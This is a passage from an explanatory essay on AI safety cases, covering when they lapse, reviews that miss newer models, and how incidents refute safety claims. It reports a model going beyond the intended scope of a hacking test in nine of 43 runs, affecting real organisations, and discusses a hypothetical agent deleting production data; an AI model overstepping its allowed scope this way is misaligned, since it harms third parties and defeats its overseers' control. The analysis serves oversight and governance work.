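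This is a serious weakness if people treat legal compliance as evidence of safety. But a published plan gives outsiders something specific to hold a developer to. A law that required developers to prove that a harm will not occur would either be impossible to obey or lead regulators to accept weak evidence as proof.

### When a safety case expires

A safety case applies to a particular system in particular conditions, so a change to either can invalidate it, even if it was originally correct. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

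The most obvious problem is that a safety review may not cover newer models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Delaney and colleagues note that by the time METR published its findings on 8 May, Anthropic had been using the stronger Claude Mythos Preview internally for more than two months. The review could have been entirely correct and still have provided little evidence about the company's riskiest model.

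Developers sometimes extend a safety case to models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's pilot report applied its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind's case relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind is working to improve because they make the product more useful. They want developers to state in a safety case which observations would invalidate it.

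Changes around the model matter too. For the database agent, a new tool might provide another route to the customer records, and a new cloud provider might store the backups differently. The company could therefore end the case early if anyone changes the model, its tools or its credentials. New information can also undermine a case when nothing has changed. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, did not become less protective when the company noticed the eleven-month gap.

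Any incident calls for a review of the claim that a harm will not occur, but whether it refutes the claim depends on how often the claim allows the harm. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. One such run is enough to refute a claim that the model never does this. If the runs were independent, the rate under those conditions was between about 10% and 36%, at 95% confidence. That range is consistent with a claim that it happens in fewer than half of such runs, but not with a claim of fewer than 1 in 100. The figures don't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without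 the safeguards of a released one.

One deletion in six months doesn't refute the company's claim that its agent deletes production data in fewer than 1 in 10 million runs. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the chance of at least one deletion in that time is about one in six. The chance of two or more is only about 1.4%, so a second deletion would make the claim hard to defend. But a single deletion can refute another claim in the same safety case, that the agent can't delete customer records. If the server accepted a command from the agent that deleted them, that claim is false, and the company can't rely on it again until it has found and blocked the route the command took.
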